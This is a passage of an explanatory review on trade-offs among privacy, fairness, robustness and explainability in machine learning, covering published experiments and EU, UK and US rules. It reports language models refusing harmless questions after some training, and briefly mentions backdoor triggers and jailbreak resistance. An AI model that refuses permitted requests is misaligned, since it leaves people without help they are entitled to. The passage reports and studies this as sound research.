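Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Tug of War Within*, studied a more direct conflict between privacy and fairness. They define privacy awareness as the share of requests for private information that a model handles properly, for instance by refusing to give someone's address. Fairness awareness is the same measure for requests that invite discrimination. Another model judges the answers. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of good answers about privacy lowered fairness awareness. Adding an equal number of fairness examples did not solve the problem, as the table shows.

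| Model | Original, fairness / privacy | Fine-tuned on both | SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 66.8% / 74.1% | 54.2% / 79.0% | 75.0% / 84.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.3% / 66.4% | 55.7% / 77.9% | 63.4% / 71.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 55.0% / 37.6% | 40.5% / 53.0% | 57.8% / 44.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 73.9% / 75.0% | 54.8% / 67.6% | 77.5% / 84.3% |

Qian and colleagues propose SPIN, a method that changes the model without training it. They attribute the conflict to parts of the network that serve both kinds of awareness, so training that improves one disturbs the other. SPIN identifies individual weights that matter for both. The importance of a weight $W$ is the average of $|W \cdot \partial L/\partial W|$ over a set of example answers, where $L$ is the loss on each answer. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero.

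The method lists the weights that matter most for fairness and those that matter most for privacy, then sets the weights on both lists to zero, except any that matter for general ability. It worked best in Qwen2 when each list contained roughly one weight in a million, and longer lists damaged the model. SPIN improved fairness and privacy awareness in all four models and left the average score on six tests of general ability unchanged or slightly higher. On Mistral and Vicuna, though, fine-tuning improved privacy awareness more, so a developer who cared only about privacy might prefer it.

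SPIN makes a model fairer by deleting weights that matter for fair answers, and the reason this works is not obvious. It also worked when the example answers were unfair or revealed private information, which suggests that the weights it finds have more to do with answering sensitive questions at all than with answering them well. The model might become fairer because removing them makes it more cautious. Qian and colleagues found that the model used phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" more often after this change. Their tests of general ability do not include harmless questions that sound sensitive, so they would not detect an increase in needless refusals.

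### What does resistance to hostile prompts cost?

A model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak, so any gain in resistance needs a second measurement of how often the model refuses harmless requests or fails ordinary tasks. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, studied the opposite direction, asking whether models stay aligned when they are trained to reason better. They compared models before and after this training, which usually aims at correct answers to mathematical problems and not at safety.

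Reasoning training raised accuracy on the MATH500 problems from 49.8% to 70.8%. Models trained on a stronger model's outputs resisted only 20% of hostile prompts, down from 80%. Models fine-tuned on written reasoning refused 82.73% of harmless questions about whether an action was wrong, up from 0.52%. These models also produced more toxic text even when the instructions forbade it, with the toxicity measure rising from 13.5% to 40.9%, so a high refusal rate on harmless questions is not evidence that a model is safe.

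The results also depended on the training method. Reinforcement learning increased toxicity less than fine-tuning on written reasoning did, but it increased stereotyping the most. Kini and colleagues scored only the final answers, so any private details in the reasoning traces would not count as leaks.

A developer cannot tell from these results how much reasoning ability a model would lose through training to resist hostile prompts. Kini and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found a tradeoff between safety training and reasoning ability. The size of the loss probably depends on the method, since a developer can train on correct answers and safe refusals together instead of one after the other.

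Asante and colleagues found a conflict between fairness and robustness to small changes in wording. They compressed language models by replacing each large table of weights with the product of two smaller ones. The compressed models usually lost less accuracy when an attacker altered words in the input, but their income predictions differed more between groups of people. The robustness gain may be smaller than it looks, because they measured robustness as the drop in accuracy under attack. A model that falls from 70% to 55% accuracy drops less than one that falls from 90% to 65%, but it is less accurate both with and without the attack.

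## What happens when several protections are combined?

A lender that wants its credit model to be private, robust, fair and explainable has to apply several protections to the same model. Most experiments add one protection and measure one or two side effects. A few measure more side effects, mostly on small models.

### One change, measured on every property

In *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) trained image classifiers to guess a person's gender, using four datasets. They changed the training in several ways, each meant to improve one property, and measured the effect on the others. The table gives the direction of each effect they report.

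| Change to training | Accuracy | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Explainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient alignment | Worse | Worse | Better | Worse | Better |
| Fairness methods, most biased models | – | – | – | Better | – |
| Fairness methods, other models | – | – | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Differential privacy | Worse | Better | Varied | Worse | Worse |
| Data augmentation | Better | Slightly worse | Better | Slightly worse | Better |

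Local gradient alignment trains a network to have similar gradients at neighbouring inputs. It probably improves robustness and explainability together because PGD attacks and gradient explanations both use those gradients.

The fairness methods helped only the most biased models and made the others less fair, so a lender should measure the bias of its plain model before trying to correct it. Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures, came closest to an improvement without drawbacks. But each row of the table shows the effect of only one change, so a developer can't tell whether augmentation would offset the drawbacks of DP.

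A 2022 survey by Gittens, Yener and Yung covers conflicts among accuracy, robustness, fairness and privacy, but Duddu and colleagues point out that it does not study their causes systematically.

### Training one model across many institutions

Banks that cannot share customer records can still train a model together through federated learning. Each bank (a "client") trains the model on its own records and sends only its parameter changes to a central server, which averages them and sends back the result. *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Wasif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with 50 clients, five of which took part in each of 20 rounds. The data were handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, brain scans for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease, and card transactions. Fairness here means that the model works about equally well for every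 client, so the results do not cover gaps between groups of people.

To even out results across clients, q-FedAvg multiplies client $k$'s update by $F_k^{\,q}$, where $F_k$ is the model's loss on that client's data. With $q = 0$, the loss doesn't affect the multiplier. With $q = 1$, the multiplier for a client with a loss of 0.8 is four times that for a client with a loss of 0.2, and with $q = 5$ it is about a thousand times as large.

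Wasif and colleagues raised $q$ from 0 to 10 under DP with a stated $\varepsilon$ of 8. Accuracy fell, especially when clients held different kinds of data, and attacks on the training data became more successful. A large $q$ probably lets one or two clients dominate each update, so the shared model fits their records more closely, much as a fairness constraint can make a network memorize a small group. Raising $\varepsilon$ made the clients' results more even, but the effect was more gradual when their data differed.

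Two cryptographic methods had smaller side effects. Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up updates without decrypting them, and secure multi-party computation splits each update into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. Wasif and colleagues conclude that both balance privacy and fairness better than DP, although they need more computation. But these methods protect against a different attacker. They hide the updates from the server and leave the finished model essentially unchanged, so anyone who can query it can attack it as before. Because they add almost no noise, they should also reduce accuracy and fairness very little.

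Some of the measurements are weak evidence about DP too. The paper's algorithm adds noise with a standard deviation equal to the largest possible change divided by $\varepsilon$, or one eighth of that change at $\varepsilon = 8$. A single release with so little noise satisfies only about $\varepsilon = 65$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. If the experiments used this formula, the guarantee was much weaker than stated. On the brain scans, the server's noise made training diverge in some runs. On the card data, every privacy method had the same accuracy, to three decimals, whether or not the clients' data were alike. Only 0.172% of the transactions were fraudulent, so a model that never reports fraud is right 99.8% of the time.

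*Toward the Tradeoffs between Privacy, Fairness and Utility in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that adding privacy made a federated model less fair but more accurate in its experiments. Noise added for privacy can improve accuracy when a model would otherwise overfit.

### Getting published protections to run

To study combinations on a larger scale, Sharma and colleagues collected 35 published protections for their Landseer framework. They dropped 11 that had no public code, four that work only on tabular data, because Landseer tests image classifiers, and six whose code had bugs they could not fix. They built 11 of the remaining 14 into Landseer.

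Researchers could get 40% of the protections to work, which is better than the roughly 20% that Olszewski and colleagues found for machine-learning papers at leading security conferences. Common obstacles were outdated software, missing settings and poor instructions. Some protections also require later stages of training to work in a particular way, which makes them hard to combine with anything else.

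These losses fell heavily on fairness, because four of the survey's five fairness methods were among the protections for tables. Landseer includes the fifth, but the published results on pairs of protections do not cover it. A lender, whose data is in tables, therefore can't learn from those results how fairness combines with privacy or robustness.

### Which pairs conflicted

Sharma and colleagues tested more than 700 combinations of protections on ResNet-20, a small network, trained on CIFAR-10. Besides privacy, robustness and explanation methods, they included defenses against theft or sabotage. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the owner trains into a model to prove ownership later. A fingerprint is a test, run after training, that checks whether a suspect model is a copy. Outlier removal deletes suspicious training examples, and backdoor removal prunes a trained network to erase hidden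 triggers an attacker planted through the training data.

The program compared each combination's scores with those of the same combination minus one protection. It ignored changes below 2%, classed those between 2% and 5% as moderate, and classed larger ones as severe. A pair conflicted if at least one score worsened by more than the threshold. The table compares the results with conclusions from five earlier papers.

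| Pair of protections | Conflict in Landseer? | Earlier conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training and DP at deployment | Yes | Same |
| DP training and a filter that cleans altered inputs | Yes | Same |
| Adversarial training and SHAP explanations | Yes | No conflict |
| DP training and SHAP explanations | No | Same |
| Adversarial training and fingerprint | Yes | Divided |
| DP training and fingerprint | Yes | No conflict |
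| Adversarial training and watermark | Yes | Same |
| Adversarial training and backdoor removal | Yes | Same |
| Watermark and backdoor removal | Yes | Same |
| DP training and outlier removal | No | Same |
| DP training and backdoor removal | No | Same |
| Backdoor removal and fingerprint | No | Same |
| Backdoor removal and SHAP explanations | No | Same |
| Fingerprint and SHAP explanations | No | Same |
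| Watermark and SHAP explanations | No | Same |

Five of the seven harmless pairs include an explanation or a fingerprint, which a developer computes from a finished model without changing it. The other two combine DP with the removal of outliers or backdoors. These may work together because DP already limits the influence of unusual training records.

Sharma and colleagues found no harm from combining DP with explanations, which seems to contradict the experiments in which private models gave less faithful explanations. The difference may come from their choice of $\varepsilon = 50$. With Gaussian noise at that setting and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, an attacker who starts with even odds can still be right more than 99.9% of the time about whether a record was in the training data. A lender that uses DP for real protection would add far more noise, and its explanations might be less faithful.

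### Stage and order

A conflict can disappear when a developer applies the same kind of protection at a different stage. Adversarial training conflicted with backdoor removal applied after training, but when Sharma and colleagues removed outliers before training instead, both scores improved by more than 5%. Adversarial training also conflicted with the fingerprint, while an input filter added after training left both robustness and the fingerprint unchanged. Using adversarial training and the filter together gave much higher robust accuracy than either alone.

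Moving a protection to another stage did not always help. The filter still lost robustness when combined with differential privacy at deployment. Removing outliers before training harmed the SHAP explanations, whereas removing backdoors after training had not harmed them.

Order mattered within a stage too, but only in larger combinations. The watermark stamps a small patch on 10% of the training pictures, and the outlier filter treats about 10% of the pictures as suspicious. With only these two protections, their order made no difference. When the developers added adversarial training or backdoor removal, the watermark survived much better if the filter had run before the stamping. A filter that runs second can throw away stamped pictures. Enough stamped pictures probably remain for the model to learn the mark in ordinary training, but too few for the mark to survive another protection.

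Protections applied before or during training interfered with others in more than 95% of combinations. This figure overstates the harm because Landseer counts improvements as well as losses as interference. The 2% threshold for interference is also low. Sharma and colleagues treated differences of up to 3% as normal variation between runs when they checked whether published code worked. If a score has a standard deviation of one point between runs, two runs will differ by more than two points about 16% of the time by chance.

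One result looks like an error. Adding SHAP explanations to five other protections raised robust accuracy by more than 5%, and so did adding a fingerprint. Neither changes the model's parameters or predictions, so the gain must come from how the program ran or scored the combination.

### Does memorization explain the conflicts?

Testing 700 combinations is expensive, so it would help to predict conflicts from how each protection works. Duddu and colleagues conjecture that protections have side effects on other risks because they change how much a model overfits or memorizes. They measure the memorization of record $i$ as

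$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in training data}] - \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}].$$

If 95% of models trained with Ana's record predict her outcome correctly, but only 40% of those trained without it do, her record has a memorization score of 0.55, the difference between the two rates. A model can memorize a few unusual records without overfitting much, so Duddu and colleagues track both memorization and overfitting.

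They then list factors that affect both protections and risks, such as the amount of data, the size of the model and the distance of training records from the decision boundary. They use earlier research to record whether each protection and each risk rises or falls with each factor. The next table shows how this scheme links adversarial training to membership inference.

| Link to adversarial training | Expected effect on membership inference |
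|---|---|
| It makes the model respond more differently to training records than to new ones | Easier |
| It needs a larger model | Easier |
| It moves most training records farther from the boundary | Harder |
| It makes the model rely on stable features | Harder |
| It works better with more training data | Harder |

Some factors predict more leakage and others predict less, and counting them would give the wrong prediction for the experiments in which adversarially trained networks leaked up to 4.5 times as much as ordinary ones. The scheme does explain why the result changes with the setting. Networks trained on only a few thousand pictures per class can memorize them, and a penalty that reduced overfitting on clothing pictures removed the extra leakage. Duddu and colleagues also used their scheme to propose two unstudied side effects and confirmed both in experiments.

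Memorization cannot explain every conflict, though. The proof in that simple setting showed that adversarial training can widen the gap between a compact class and a spread-out one even if the developer knows both distributions exactly, in which case the model has no training records to memorize. The conflict comes from where the best cut-off lies, so more data or less overfitting would not remove it.

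### How a prediction rule compares with measurements

Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) later proposed DEF\CON, a rule that uses answers to questions about two protections to predict whether they will work together, without training any models. Landseer tested 11 pairs on which Duddu, Zhang and Asokan had reached a conclusion, and its measurements agree with their conclusions on eight.

One of those eight agreements came from Duddu and colleagues' experiments, not from their rule. DEF\CON predicted that adversarial training and backdoor removal would combine well, but its own tests showed a conflict, as Landseer's did. The rule therefore made at most seven correct predictions out of 11, compared with six from guessing that every pair conflicts. In all four misses, Duddu and colleagues expected no conflict and Sharma and colleagues measured one.

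The disagreements have different explanations:

- **Adversarial training and fingerprint.** Szyller and Asokan (2023) also found no conflict, but they used another form of adversarial training and reported only whether the fingerprint survived. Lukas and colleagues (2019), who used different methods on the same data and network design as Landseer, did find a conflict.
- **Adversarial training and explanations.** Duddu, Zhang and Asokan tested a two-layer network on clothing and faces with one explanation method, and Sharma and colleagues used a deeper network, other pictures and a version of SHAP. Either result could be right for its own setting.
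- **DP and fingerprint.** This fingerprint checks whether a suspect model treats the owner's training records differently from other records. DP reduces exactly that difference, so the memorization account gives a reason to expect the conflict that the rule missed. Szyller and Asokan judged the private model by its accuracy, which would not show whether its privacy had suffered.

A developer could use the rule to decide which pairs to test first, but a prediction that two protections will combine well is not reliable enough to replace the test. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present *AMULET*, a software library that makes such tests easier. It covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness, with five datasets of pictures and tables, and a developer can apply a protection against one risk and then run attacks for the others. None of the 11 earlier libraries they surveyed supports this.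 They also added a language model with 3 billion parameters and tested how DP-SGD changes its vulnerability to planted triggers. Unlike Amulet, Landseer measures the effects of many protections on each other.

### Would causal knowledge remove the conflicts?

Binkyte and colleagues attribute conflicts among the properties to the different kinds of stability they require, rather than to memorization. These kinds of stability clash when developers demand them for every signal in the data. A causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, would let a developer block only the signals that a property forbids. The researchers argue that this causal knowledge is necessary for satisfying several properties at once, since data alone generally cannot show which correlations reflect stable causes.

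They illustrate this with 6,000 simulated patients in three hospitals. A model predicts which patients will return within 30 days. Age group affects the risk of returning in three ways. Its effect through laboratory results counts as legitimate, while its effect through insurance type and its direct effect count as unfair. Each hospital's policy also affects the risk. A recording artefact differs between hospitals but has no effect on the patients.

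| Method | What the model uses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Age, laboratory results, insurance, artefact | Accurate, but worst on fairness, privacy and robustness |
| Noise on every feature | The same, with noise | Large loss of accuracy; an attacker can still infer insurance type |
| Fairness penalty | Laboratory results, insurance, artefact | Fairer, but less accurate and more dependent on the artefact |
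| Partial causal knowledge | Laboratory results, insurance, artefact, with insurance varied during training and extra simulated hospitals | Best in an unseen hospital |
| Full causal graph | Laboratory results, hospital | Best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability |

A model that uses the artefact as a shortcut can fail at a new hospital. The artefact averages 0 in the first hospital and 1.5 in the second, where hospital policy adds 0.2 and 0.8 to the risk score, respectively. A model trained only on these two hospitals can learn the line $0.2 + 0.4 \times \text{artefact}$. In the third hospital the artefact averages 3.0, so the line gives 1.4, but the true policy effect is −0.3. Knowing which hospital a patient is in does not prevent this error at a hospital the model has never seen. The method with partial causal knowledge did better there because it trained on more hospitals.

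The full graph's advantage on the other measures comes partly from the study's design, as Binkyte and colleagues largely acknowledge. They score explainability as the share of the variation in predictions that comes from legitimate variables, so a model that uses only those variables automatically gets a perfect score. Fairness and privacy both depend on insurance type, so ignoring it improves both. Their only privacy test was whether an attacker could infer a patient's insurance type, and they expect formal DP to do better against membership inference.

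The accuracy result is also less impressive than it looks. Age and insurance type affect readmission in the simulation, so with enough data a model that had every variable would be at least as accurate as one that ignored these two. The causal model was probably more accurate because it was the only one given the patient's hospital, while the others had only the artefact as a noisy clue to it. A fairer comparison would give every method the hospital, and it might show that ignoring age and insurance reduces accuracy.

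The wider argument has some support. Binkyte and colleagues cite work by Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020) in which causal models resisted membership inference better and lost less accuracy under DP. A model that relies on stable causes is less likely to memorize accidental patterns in its training data. A causal graph does not add records, though. If the lender has only 50 borrowers from a small group, the graph can show which features matter for them, but DP noise may still hide how much each one matters.

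Outside a simulation, developers rarely know the causal graph. Experts can disagree about it, and methods that infer it from data rely on assumptions that may be false. Training on data from many settings requires less causal knowledge, but it fails if every setting contains the same misleading correlation. Suppose the lender finds that applicants from some districts default more often. The district may affect repayment through local job losses, or it may stand in for ethnicity, and the same loan records could fit both graphs. If the lender picks the wrong one, it either discards a legitimate signal or keeps a discriminatory one that counts as justified under its explainability score.

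Even the right diagram would not settle whether to use the district, because, as Binkyte and colleagues concede, people may consider a factor unfair although it affects the outcome. For example, an applicant can reasonably object to being refused a loan because a factory near their home closed.

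## Can a developer satisfy frameworks that ask for all four properties?

Several official frameworks list privacy, robustness, fairness and explainability among the properties AI systems should have. The main ones acknowledge that these properties can conflict, so even a careful developer may not be able to achieve all four fully. They set no numerical minimum for any of the properties and leave most of the choice about how to balance them to the developer.

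### What the frameworks require

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*. Systems should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Robustness falls partly under reliability and partly under security and resilience. NIST considers accurate but opaque systems undesirable, along with secure but unfair ones, but sets no threshold at which either becomes acceptable. It expects developers to balance the characteristics for the system's intended use. It also names specific conflicts, such as privacy methods that lower accuracy when data is sparse and so affect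 fairness.

NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, so the wording on fairness may change.

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in 2019 by the European Commission's expert group on AI, are also voluntary. Their seven requirements include technical robustness, privacy, transparency, and non-discrimination. The group expected tensions among these requirements and advised developers to justify and document each tradeoff and keep it under review. It also advised them not to go ahead with a system in its existing form if no tradeoff is ethically acceptable.

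The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organizations to strike "an appropriate balance between competing interests". In *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, it calls "zero tolerance" of risk unrealistic and says the law does not require it. But according to Digital Strategy Consulting's *New AI data protection rules*, the ICO holds that organizations cannot trade away compliance with data protection principles. In 2019, the ICO warned that deep learning may force a choice between accuracy and explainability, and that explanations can disclose private information about people in the training data. The ICO's guidance has since gained a chapter on fairness, which covers "inherent trade-offs".

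The EU's AI Act is binding law. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used for credit assessment. These rules distinguish the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. A lender that builds and uses its own credit model is both. The next table summarizes *Article 10* on data, *Article 13* on transparency, *Article 15* on robustness and *Article 86* on explaining individual decisions. The summaries of Articles 10, 13 and 86 are based on the European Commission's consolidated text.

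| Property | What the Act requires for high-risk systems | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Consistent performance throughout the system's life; defences against adversarial examples where appropriate | "Appropriate" |
| Fairness | Representative data; a check for biases likely to cause harm or illegal discrimination; measures to reduce them | "Appropriate" measures |
| Explainability | Output that the deployer can interpret; explanations for people whom a decision seriously affects | "Sufficiently transparent"; "clear and meaningful" |
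| Privacy | Compliance with data protection law; defences against attacks on confidentiality where appropriate | Set by data protection law; "appropriate" defences |

The Act requires the provider to state the system's accuracy and tested level of robustness in the instructions for use, along with its performance for particular groups where appropriate. But the Act does not specify which attacks to use in the robustness test, and weak attacks inflate the result, so a robustness figure means little unless the provider also lists the attacks it used.

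The Act also allows for conflicts between its requirements. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to consider how the requirements interact and to aim for "an appropriate balance" in meeting them.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment in the first group. The legislators explained that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *Data and data governance guideline*, from Spain's AI supervisory agency AESIA, describes European standards on bias and data quality as still under development. Those standards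 may eventually provide some of the missing numbers.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026 and has not been postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed, so its effect before December 2027 is uncertain.

The amendment also exempts systems on the market before the deadline from the high-risk requirements until the provider significantly changes their design. This could discourage improvements. If retraining an old credit model with DP counts as a significant change, a provider that does so would lose the exemption.

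### Three ways to satisfy a framework

A developer can satisfy a framework by assessing the risks, measuring each property, reducing the problems found, and recording the reasons for any tradeoff. None of the experimental results prevent this. Most of the text in these frameworks is about process, and a lender could follow all of it and still end up with a model that is neither very private nor very robust.

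On a stricter reading, the model must reach a stated minimum on every property. Whether this is possible depends on the minimums. Bu and Zhang trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with both DP and adversarial training, using features learned from public images. At $\varepsilon = 2$, it had 90.5% clean accuracy and 53.6% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. It would pass if the minimums were $\varepsilon \le 2$, 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy, but would fail if the clean accuracy minimum were 92%. Their private model tuned for clean accuracy would meet that higher minimum, with 92.9%, but its robust accuracy was zero.

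Bu and Zhang did not measure accuracy gaps or the fidelity of explanations on these models. Experiments on other combinations are also incomplete; for example, the reported results for a private and fair network on census data do not cover attacks on its inputs. So there is good evidence that a developer can reach useful minimums on two properties at once, but much less evidence for all four. Because the frameworks set no numbers, a developer who uses this reading must choose the minimums, and can make the test easy or impossible to pass by setting them low or high.

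The strictest reading of the frameworks is that a model must reach the best possible level on every property. A useless model can come close. A credit model that refuses everyone, whatever the training data, has $\varepsilon = 0$. No change to an application alters its decision, it treats every group alike, and the explanation "we refuse everyone" is completely faithful. The conflict appears when the model must also be accurate, which both frameworks ask for. NIST's list starts with "valid and reliable", and Article 15 covers accuracy as well as robustness.

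An accurate model cannot have the best possible privacy, because at $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0$ every training set produces the same distribution of models, so the model learns nothing from its data. Tsipras and colleagues prove that for some data, no classifier can have both the highest clean accuracy and the highest robust accuracy. No framework described here requires the best level on everything, which would be impossible.

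### Testing for bias with protected data

To check whether its model refuses too many applicants from one ethnic group, the lender needs to know applicants' ethnicity, but privacy law restricts the collection of that data. Removing ethnicity from the model's inputs does not prevent unfair refusals, because other features, such as postcode, can act as proxies for it.

*Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) illustrates this with an example based on a real Dutch audit. A government agency looks for students who claim the higher grant for living away from home while still living with their parents. Its system uses type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Although none of these records ethnicity, together they may predict it. The agency can check this only if it knows the students' ethnicity. Public statistics by postcode are a poor substitute because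 they describe everyone who lives in an area, not just the students who receive grants.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of "special categories" of personal data, with exceptions. EU equality directives protect six characteristics. Four of them overlap with the special categories (disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation), but age and gender do not. The lender can therefore compare younger and older applicants under the ordinary data protection rules, but it needs an exception to compare ethnic groups. Explicit consent is one exception, but someone who needs a loan may not feel free to refuse, and van Bekkum notes that organizations often cannot obtain valid consent.

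The original AI Act added an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process the data needed to correct bias. This left out some developers who needed it. Van Bekkum mentions the Dutch dating app Breeze, whose developer had to correct bias in its matching algorithm but could not use the exception because dating apps are not on the high-risk list. The 2026 regulation moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to AI systems that are not high-risk. It already applies, so providers can start testing for bias before the high-risk rules take effect.

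The exception has strict conditions. The developer must:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job;
- limit reuse, control and record access, and use up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonyms;
- keep the data from all other parties;
- delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
- record why the processing was strictly necessary.

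The EU's data protection authorities had asked for such limits in January 2026, recommending that any extension be clearly defined and cover only strictly necessary processing, the National Law Review reported.

These conditions protect applicants but make some kinds of testing difficult. A lender that deletes the ethnicity data after correcting a bias cannot use it to check the next version of the model, and the ban on access by other parties could keep an outside auditor from repeating the test. The choice of remedy also affects how much ethnicity data the lender needs. Separate clipping limits for each group would require the ethnicity of everyone in the training data, while the method of Esipova and colleagues would require it only for the test.

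Van Bekkum reads the original exception as covering bias in development datasets but not bias encoded in the model. That would be a serious omission, because DP-SGD and adversarial training can widen accuracy gaps between groups without changing the data. Article 4a still ties providers of high-risk systems to the rules on datasets, but its second paragraph, which covers deployers and other systems, refers to likely biases in general. A lender that both builds and uses its credit model could therefore probably test the model's decisions as a deployer, though no court has settled this.

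DP can protect the published results of such a test with little loss of accuracy. Suppose the lender reports how many errors the model made in each ethnic group, and the group sizes are public. One applicant can change a count by at most one, so the lender can add random noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$ errors. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise in the error rate has a standard deviation of 2.8 percentage points for a group of 50 and 0.03 points for a group of 5,000. If the true error rate is 15%, the small group's result already varies by about 5 points by chance. The legal difficulty remains, because DP limits what outsiders can learn from the result, while the GDPR also restricts what the lender itself may collect and use.

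### Explaining decisions without giving the model away

The duty to explain decisions conflicts with a lender's interest in protecting its model, since a few hundred counterfactual explanations can be enough to train a close copy. How serious the conflict is depends on how much detail the law requires.

Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". It does not require gradients, exact scores or the closest counterfactual. The lender could tell Ana that it refused her mainly because of her debts and short credit history. A competitor would learn much less from this than from an exact threshold, but Ana would also learn less about what to change.

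Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc argues that it matters only when the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the GDPR's right in a case about a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

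The court also considered trade secrets. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation and decides how much to disclose. Only a person affected by a decision has the right to an explanation, so a competitor could use that right only through real customers who agreed to help, not by inventing applicants.

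Neither rule determines how much copying the lender must tolerate. The lender can reduce the risk by giving reasons without exact numbers, but an explanation too vague for Ana to tell what affected the decision would not be "clear and meaningful".

### Two regulators, one model

So far a single developer has been balancing the properties. In practice, different authorities may enforce them. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, simulated a company that builds a model, a regulator that limits $\varepsilon$, and another that limits unfairness. They measured unfairness by $\gamma$, the difference between groups in the rate of some prediction. Each regulator fines the company in proportion to how far it exceeds the limit. The company chooses the model that minimizes

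$$\text{error} + \lambda_p C_p \max(0, \hat\varepsilon - \varepsilon) + \lambda_f C_f \max(0, \hat\gamma - \gamma),$$

where $\hat\varepsilon$ and $\hat\gamma$ are the model's actual values. The regulators choose the size of the fines through $C_p$ and $C_f$. The factors $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_f$ convert the fines into an equivalent loss of accuracy for the company.

Yaghini and colleagues estimated $\lambda_p$ at 0.01 on photographs of faces. With $C_p = 1$, exceeding the privacy limit by 4 is therefore as bad for the company as losing 4 percentage points of accuracy. If the weaker privacy raises accuracy by 5 points, the company gains by breaking the limit. With $C_p = 1.5$, the same violation is as bad as losing 6 points, so the company is better off complying.

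The first runs of the simulation had no fines and used three sets of face photographs and one of handwritten digits. In every case the company started with a model that met both limits, then adjusted it to gain accuracy until it broke one of them. On the digits, the model became fairer than the regulator required but broke the privacy limit, because the fairness measure there was the accuracy gap that DP creates, which shrinks as privacy weakens. Weakening privacy therefore served both the company and the fairness regulator, at the expense of the privacy regulator.

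Fines worked, but the regulators could not set them independently. In one experiment, they began with a privacy fine $C_p$ and a fairness fine $C_f$ of 1, and many of the models broke the fairness limit by about 6 points. Raising both fines to 3 ended the fairness violations but made the privacy violations larger, even though the privacy fine had tripled. Raising $C_p$ to 4.5 ended the privacy violations too.

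The training method used for the faces lets a model decline to answer when an answer would make its results less fair. With $C_p = 1.5$ and $C_f = 3$, the company met the fairness limit without losing accuracy, but its model answered fewer questions. With a lower $C_f$, the model answered up to 8% more questions, but the gaps between groups were larger. In the lender's case, applicants who got no answer would have to wait for a loan officer, and a test of accuracy alone would not count them.

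The results also depended on who moved first. When the company chose its model before the regulators responded, the model's accuracy and the share of questions it answered were each 5 points higher on average than when the regulators announced their limits first. The difference between groups rose by only 0.02, but $\varepsilon$ was 4 higher. Yaghini and colleagues conclude that regulators should state their limits first.

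Current law is closer to the version in which the company moves first. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level, the developer decides what that means for its model, and an authority judges the choice later. If the simulation reflects practice, this order favours accuracy, mostly at the expense of privacy. But the size of the effect was measured on face classification with a single training method, and Yaghini and colleagues warn that limits suited to one task may not suit another. They also left out robustness and explainability.

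The simulation assumes that both regulators can check compliance. Checking fairness is relatively easy, since a regulator can run the model on its own test data if it knows which group each person belongs to. Yaghini and colleagues acknowledge that estimating $\varepsilon$ from a finished model's answers is much harder. A regulator that limited $\varepsilon$ would need access to the training code and records, because the company could otherwise report a lower value than it used.

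## How should a developer decide which property comes first?

The frameworks leave most of the ranking to the developer. The example below uses invented numbers to show why measurements alone cannot determine the order. Suppose the lender has trained five credit models with different protections and scored each on three measures.

| Model (invented) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy gap | Membership advantage |
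|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 4 points | 12% |
| B | 86% | 9 points | 2% |
| C | 88% | 2 points | 15% |
| D | 86% | 4 points | 3% |
| E | 85% | 5 points | 4% |

At a membership advantage of 12%, an attacker guesses right 56% of the time. The lender can discard E, because D is better on all three measures. The other four form the Pareto front, so choosing one over another means accepting a worse result on at least one measure.

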